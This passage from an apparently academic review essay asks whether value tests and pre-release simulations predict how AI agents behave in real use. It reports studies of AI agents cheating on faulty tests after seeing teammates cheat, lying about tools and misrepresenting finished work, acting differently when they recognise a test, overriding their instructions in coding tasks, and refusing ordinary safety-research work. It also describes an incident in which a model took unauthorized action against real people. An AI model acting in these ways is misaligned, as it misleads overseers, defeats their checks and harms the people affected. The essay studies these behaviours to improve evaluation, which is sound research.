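On all four inventories, agents that shared a model were the most similar, while sharing a harness made hardly any difference. A harness seems to change a model's priorities without pushing different models toward the same ones, and part of each model's ranking survives. These averages are rough because they come from only three models. Some of the change may also be noise, since each value appears in only about 26 of the benchmark's tasks on average.

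An operator can also try to change an agent's priorities by adding a skill, a document of instructions that the harness loads. Dong and colleagues wrote skills that put the five moral foundations in an order far from each model's usual one. Across seven combinations of model and harness, an average of 2.7 foundations ended up in the requested position. When the same text was in the prompt instead, the average was 1.0, which is what a random order would give.

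The skills worked much less well on Schwartz's ten values. In six of the seven combinations, the resulting order was closer to the reverse of the requested order than to the requested order. Security stayed in the top three in all six, although the skills had ranked it last or next to last. The models' emphasis on security may be hard to change, or the tasks may offer few sensible ways to neglect it. Either way, a firm that writes a ranking of values into a skill can't assume its agent will follow that ranking.

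### Coding agents under value conflict

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents instructions that favored one value, then added comments to the code that argued for another. In one version, the instructions told the agent to export users' records without anonymizing them, and the comments argued for privacy. Another version reversed the two sides. Each agent worked through 12 requests per run, with ten runs of each version.

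GPT-5 mini exported the raw records as instructed when there were no comments, but with the comments it anonymized the records against its instructions in nearly every case. In the reversed version, it almost never gave up privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted toward privacy, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from it. Drift often grew during a run. When GPT-5 mini's instructions favored efficiency and the comments favored security, its violation rate rose to 100 percent by the ninth request. A single chat question asked before the job would miss this change because it yields only one answer for the whole run.

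Saebo and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as a sign that some models strongly value privacy and security. But the arguments on the two sides may not have been equally strong. One comment for privacy was a mandatory notice about European data protection law, while one against it mentioned a loss of accuracy. An agent that deferred to whichever message sounded more official might have behaved the same way.

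Some of the apparent choices were probably mistakes. In another task, the researchers told agents to write certain passwords directly into the code and counted leaving them out as a violation in favor of security. GPT-5 mini and Grok left them out more and more often, even without opposing comments. But an AI judge that looked for deliberate violations found none, so the agents may have lost track of the instruction.

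The researchers inferred the models' values from the drift itself, so they had no separate score that could have predicted it. They could get one by asking the same models, in a new conversation, how they rank privacy against usefulness. Slama and colleagues did measure preferences separately, and detected no effect of those preferences on complex agentic tasks.

### When other agents cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule in 7 percent of cases. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted,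 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Even an agent's behavior in one version of this task was an unreliable guide to its behavior in another.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one accepted cheat in the record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |

A buyer who had seen only the first column would have chosen GPT-4.1 over Terra, but GPT-4.1 cheated more than Terra once a teammate had cheated. Luna's 44 percent is also far above its 7 percent when working alone. Vaid traced a similar difference to one sentence, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents that saw no teammate's work, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when it was left out.

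An accepted cheat may signal to an agent that cheating is allowed, but it also shows the agent how to pass a test that had seemed impossible. Both effects probably contributed. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent, which suggests that permission matters. But most agents still copied the method, even though they knew the auditors had rejected it. If Luna seldom cheats alone partly because it doesn't find a way to, its low rate of cheating is weaker evidence that it respects the rule.

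Whether agents cheated also depended on the problem. On one problem, in networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### Do the values belong to the model or to the system?

These results raise the question of what a value attribution should be about. One could attribute honesty to Claude Sonnet 4.6, or only to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a certain harness with certain skills. The two views imply different patterns in the data. An agent's score can be divided as follows:

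*score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the harness + effect of the combination + noise*

A buyer can rely on a model's values to carry over to a new harness if the model's effect is large, but not if the effect of the model-harness combination is large. Suppose model A discloses the missing ledger in 80 percent of jobs in one harness and 60 percent in another, while model B's rates are reversed. Neither model is more honest than the other, but a client can rely on the disclosure rate of each combination. To separate the effect of the combination from noise, a researcher has to run each combination several times.

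Dong and colleagues argue that developers will increasingly have to align harnesses and skills rather than models alone. The large shifts between harnesses are a reason to attribute values to the harness as well as the model. Another is that a firm usually buys or builds the whole system. But agents that shared a model still resembled each other more than agents that didn't, so measuring the model still has some use for someone who hasn't yet chosen a harness.

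If we treat a system as having its own values, we also need to limit what counts as part of the system. In Vaid's experiments, the model and the rule stayed the same while the record of teammates' work changed. If that record were part of the system, a team with an accepted cheat in its record would be a different system with different values. Every change of circumstances would then create a new system, and no failed forecast could count against a claim about a system's values.

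The system can reasonably be defined as the model, harness and skills, which the operator fixes before the work begins. Anything the agent encounters while working, such as a teammate's cheat, a comment in the code or a missing ledger, is part of the situation. A value should hold across situations, so GPT-5.6 Luna's good behavior when it worked alone is poor evidence that it values following the rules. The evidence is stronger for Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, although those cases all involved the same kind of programming problem.

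## Do tests before release predict behavior in real use?

Tests before release can forecast fairly well how often a chatbot will misbehave in common ways, if they reuse real conversations. But the best forecasts don't attribute any value to the model, and no published study seems to have checked whether a value score predicts conduct after release. Some value ratings correlated with safety on HarmBench, but HarmBench is another test, not a measure of behavior in real use.

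### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method on OpenAI's own models that works as follows:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
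4. Another model counts how often each known kind occurs, and this rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers count the same behaviors in real conversations in the same way.

The random sample is the main difference from ordinary safety tests, which use prompts chosen because they are likely to cause failures. A model that fails on 10 percent of those prompts might fail in one real conversation in a thousand or one in a million, depending on how often users write anything similar.

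The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the most convincing because the researchers made them before looking at the results. They registered a first set before the model's release, then improved the simulation and filed a revised set after the release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

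### How accurate the forecasts were

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. Seven of the 20 behaviors are forms of dishonesty, and the table gives their rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
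| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 2 | 35 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49 | 15 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. In real use, this happened 21 times as often as predicted.

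Across 60 combinations of behavior and release, the forecasts correlated with the real rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviors are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, which were available without any simulation. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their forecasts would beat the old rates overall, but the forecasts did not (p = 0.66). In the table, the old rate was closer to the real rate for five of the seven behaviors.

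A stricter check compares the predicted change since GPT-5.2 with the real change. Across the 20 behaviors, the two correlate at about 0.4, or 0.7 if calculator hacking is excluded. Both figures are rough, and they are slightly too high because errors in GPT-5.2's rates affect both the predicted and the real change. The simulation therefore seems to add some information beyond the old rates, but much less than the 0.91 figure suggests.

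The simulation predicted the direction of changes in real use better than an ordinary test did. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, which cover nine kinds of forbidden content. Among the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts in seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test could not register a change. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. This second comparison is closer to the situation of a developer deciding whether to release a model, who doesn't yet know which rates will change a lot.

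Researchers can also use the difficult prompts to forecast the rate itself, by fitting a line to earlier models' test results and real rates. For help with nonviolent crime, this method predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the simulation predicted 12.0. The real rate was 11.4. The simulation was more accurate for six of the nine kinds of content. Its overall advantage is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers don't count it as a confirmed prediction because they corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the results.

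To find the source of the errors, they had GPT-5.4 reply again to real conversations that users had had with GPT-5.4. Any difference from the real rate then came from the simulation, such as a search tool that worked differently. These differences explained most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering may therefore remove many of the largest errors. But the real rate of a typical behavior also varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation.

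The same AI grader counted misbehavior in both the simulated and the real conversations. If it consistently misses a certain kind of lie, both rates will be too low and will still agree. The results show that the method can forecast the rate the grader will find in real conversations, which is accurate only if the grader is.

### What would a value attribution add?

An insurer can forecast how many accidents its customers will have without knowing which of them are careful. Similarly, deployment simulation forecasts how often a model will behave in a given way without explaining why. If such forecasts are good enough, one may wonder why anyone should measure a model's values at all.

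One possible reason is that a single value could affect several behaviors. If models differ in how much they value honesty, a model that lies more about its tools should also tend to fabricate more facts and conceal more uncertainty. The table gives little support to this idea. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, lying about tools and calculator hacking each became about three times as common, concealed uncertainty and misrepresented work hardly changed, and false claims of background work fell by half. No single change in an honesty score could have predicted all of this. But two models are a very small sample, and changes in tools or users may have hidden a common trend.

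A value would be more useful where there are no old conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a large change in what a model can do. Suppose a developer turns a chatbot into a bookkeeping agent. Few of the old chats involve a missing ledger, so replaying them reveals little about how often the agent will admit that one is missing. If adding the honesty score made the forecast more accurate than one based on the chat simulation alone, the score would have incremental validity in the kind of new situation that a value is supposed to cover.

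Such forecasts can be much less accurate when they rely on public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replaced OpenAI's private logs with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Within a given kind of misbehavior, five models' order in the simulation correlated with their order in real use at 0.57 on average, so even old conversations helped to rank models. But the errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehavior related to agent work, which is rare in WildChat.

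### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. It can make tests less predictive because a model may behave differently once it recognizes the test. The results may then overstate or understate how well the model behaves in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it expects to be judged, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

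If every model's disclosure rate shifted by the same amount between tests and real use, their ranking would stay the same. But if model A discloses the missing ledger in 95 percent of tests and 65 percent of real jobs, while model B does so in 85 percent of tests and 80 percent of real jobs, a developer who relies on the test will pick A, even though B discloses it more often in real use.

Ordinary tests are easy for a model to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4 percent of real conversations and, by OpenAI's count, 5.1 percent of simulated ones. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being monitored or graded in 62 to 76 percent of cases during alignment tests,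 compared with 0.12 percent in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison and reports that, except in jailbreak tests, the model mentioned testing about as often in tests as in real use.

These figures show that models can tell tests apart, but not that they act on the difference. *Xeno-Interpretability* provides more direct evidence: *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were in a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. A model might also react to a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) therefore proposes measuring the effect on behavior directly, as a "safety validity gap":

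*gap = |S(test-like) − S(deployment-like)|*

*S* is a safety measure, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Each model has a value of *S* for each of two versions of a situation, which differ only in how much they resemble a test. Predicting which model is safer requires knowing how much the difference between these two values varies from model to model.

### One sentence about alignment

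*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured how models' answers change when they are told they are being tested. The study asked 20 models to act as a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios combined high or low levels of five factors: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times with the opening sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it.

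The sentence lowered average willingness by 13.43 points, from 20.72 to 7.29, and willingness fell in all 20 models. But the fall ranged from 5 to 27 points, which is enough to change the order of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was more willing than the typical model without the sentence, averaging 26.83, but averaged 0.06 with it, close to the lowest possible score.

The sentence also changed which facts most influenced the models' answers. Without it, the probability of success had the largest influence on 17 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest influence on 12. The main change was that success and domestic support counted for less. Relative to the spread of each model's answers, the influence of civilian victims barely changed on average. A researcher would therefore have inferred different priorities from the announced test than from the plain version.

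Chupilkin treats this as a reaction to the wording and doesn't claim that any model was faking. The sentence may have worked as an instruction to give a humane answer, much as the plea for effort in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment worked as an instruction to write better. If willingness also fell in a third version that announced a test of strategic skill, that would suggest the models were reacting to tests in general rather than to an implied instruction. The plain version doesn't show how models behave in real use either, since it is also an artificial question that asks for a number. The experiment, which Chupilkin did not preregister, shows how far one sentence can move a value measurement, but it doesn't show which version better predicts behavior in real use.

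### Simulated and real agent work

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tried to make its tests of coding agents harder to recognize. The researchers started with records of the institute's own staff using the coding agent Claude Code. They used a model to summarize the tasks in these records, then ran the same tasks in a simulated environment where another model played the user and supplied the output of the tools. Models that saw a real and a simulated record side by side could hardly tell which was the test. The best was right 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than chance.

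The simulation was much less convincing when the task gave agents an opportunity to sabotage safety research at an AI company. Models could usually distinguish these records from real ones, and often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues distinguish test awareness caused by an unrealistic environment, which better software can reduce, from test awareness caused by the task itself. The second kind is harder to avoid, but it doesn't always make the test a poor predictor. If a real request to retrain a company's AI would make the model equally suspicious, it may behave the same way in both settings.

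The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. This is weak evidence about real use, since a model might sabotage research only when it is confident nobody will catch it. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Staff then saw the same behavior in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format some text because it came from descriptions of the test scenarios, and it initially refused to help alter records so that models would report being in real use. Two anecdotes can't establish a rate, but they show that the refusals also happened outside the tests.

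In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later compared simulated tests with a serious incident. In July 2026, a model the institute was testing in a cybersecurity exercise took unauthorized action against real people outside the exercise. The team replayed the situation in simulation and created 100 new simulated scenarios. The model usually repeated the behavior in the replays. In the new scenarios, it carried the same kind of action to its final stage in 60 percent of runs, more often than any of the seven other models tested.

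The simulated tests therefore reproduced the kind of behavior seen in the incident and picked out the model involved. But the researchers wrote the scenarios afterward, when they knew what to look for, so the match isn't a successful forecast. The other results are also hard to interpret because some models suspected the situations weren't real. One model stated in 89 percent of runs that its tools were returning invented results, and it might have behaved differently with real ones. Newer models from the developer whose model was in the incident misbehaved less but suspected an alignment test more often, so it's unclear how much they had improved.

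Bad behavior still matters even if the model thought the situation was simulated. In the incident itself, the model wrongly described real people as part of the exercise. An agent that treats simulated people badly can harm real people if it mistakes them for simulated ones.

### Conversation logs as a criterion

Logs of real conversations seem an obvious criterion for checking a value score, since they record what models do when nobody is testing them. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) draws on a week of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers kept 308,210 conversations that called for judgment rather than just facts, and had Claude name the values that each reply expressed. This produced 3,307 different labels. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 percent of conversations), professionalism (22.9 percent) and transparency (17.4 percent).

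Users largely determine which values come up in real use. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" unusually often when people asked for relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events. When users expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one in 20.1 percent of cases where it supported them, but in only 1.2 percent of cases where it strongly resisted. So if one company's customers talk about honesty more than another's, its model may appear to value honesty more even if the two models are identical.

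Cases where Claude resists the user are more informative, because its reply can't simply echo the user's values. Huang and colleagues found that Claude stated its ethical principles more openly in these cases. But strong resistance occurred in only 3 percent of conversations, mostly when people wanted something that Anthropic's rules forbid. These cases may show more about how Claude applies those rules than about how it weighs honesty against a client's comfort.

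A log also leaves out facts that a judge would need. If a client asks for a summary of her accounts and Claude writes a clear, professional one, the log may not show that a ledger was missing. A judge could then label the reply "transparency" even though it concealed the missing ledger. People who checked the labels agreed with them 98.8 percent of the time, but they checked only whether the labels fit the conversations.

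Deployment simulation can control for differences between models' users. A researcher could take one set of conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and have every model write the next reply. Because all the models would be answering the same users' requests, she could test whether those with higher honesty scores corrected users' mistakes more often. This wouldn't capture how users respond over a long conversation, but it would provide a fairer criterion than each model's own logs.

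### The missing gold standard

Researchers have no agreed criterion for checking tests of the most dangerous tendencies. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated each study on whether it measured the right property, covered all of it, and would generalize beyond the experiment. They did not rate criterion validity because no established "gold-standard" measures of these properties exist.

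That is a good reason not to score the studies on criterion validity, but prediction is still relevant. Uuk and colleagues define criterion validity as agreement with an already validated standard. Cronbach and Meehl's argument about thermometers requires less, since agreement with several rough criteria can be enough reason to trust a measure. Researchers could check a measure of deception against lies about tools in real use, for example, even if nobody regards such lies as the definitive form of deception.

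How well such results generalize is a harder question. None of the 19 studies earned the top rating for generalization, and Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible research may never earn it for the most dangerous properties. A researcher can safely count a model's lies about tools, but can't let a model escape to find out whether a test predicted it. Confidence in predictions of escape therefore depends on a theory that connects escape to less dangerous acts, and correct predictions of those acts only partly support the theory.

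### Forecasting behavior that is rare and severe

Some severe acts are observable in principle but too rare to appear in a sample. If a developer sees no cases in *n* independent conversations, the highest rate compatible with this result, at the usual 95 percent level, is about

*upper limit = 3/n*

A million conversations without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of three in a million. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 300 failures daily. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of including at least one case. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published for a later model, warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

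One remedy is to sample risky situations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves accounts with a missing ledger. The developer replays 5,000 of these and finds that the model invents the missing figures in 50, or 1 percent. The overall rate is then 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. The developer would need about 50 million random conversations to find as many cases. But the calculation covers only failures in the situations she thought of, and it depends on knowing how common those situations are.

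Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast unwanted behaviors by extrapolating from the worst prompts in a sample. For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model will respond with the behavior. The highest probability in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows. If the worst of 100 prompts produces the behavior 0.01 percent of the time, the worst of 1,000 produces it 0.1 percent of the time, and the worst of 10,000 produces it 1 percent of the time, then the worst of 100,000 should produce it about 10 percent of the time. Their forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviors that included seeking power and helping with dangerous chemistry. The method assumes that later users will write the same sorts of prompts as those in the sample.

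A third approach divides a rare event into more common steps. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, rank replies by severity and repeatedly search near the worst ones. The probability of the severe event *F* is then a product:

*P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | Fₘ₋₁)*

where each *F* with a number is a milder event that includes the next one. If 10 percent of replies reach the first level, 10 percent of those reach the second, 10 percent of those reach the third and 20 percent of those are severe, the probability is 0.0002, or one in 5,000. No single step requires finding anything rarer than one in ten. The method needed as few as 200 replies to estimate how often models write extremely long answers. Its prompts came from an artificial distribution, though, and Eshra and colleagues say that the results don't estimate how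 often the behavior occurs in real use.

The steps also need a measure of severity that rises gradually toward the event. Excessive length has such a measure. Dishonest bookkeeping might too, ranging from a vague remark about incomplete records to an invented ledger. But a model that behaves perfectly until it is sure it won't be caught would show no milder signs to track.

A measured value could help here if the same disposition produced both common, minor lapses and rare, serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll report a result that seems to support this. They ranked models by how often an AI judge found anything wrong with their replies to ordinary WildChat messages. For 11 models, this ranking correlated at 0.97 with their ranking on Petri, a tool that creates artificial high-stakes situations to look for deception and similar behavior. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that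 Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as factual errors and excessive compliance. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to remove the common faults from Petri's scores and check whether minor lapses still predict serious ones.
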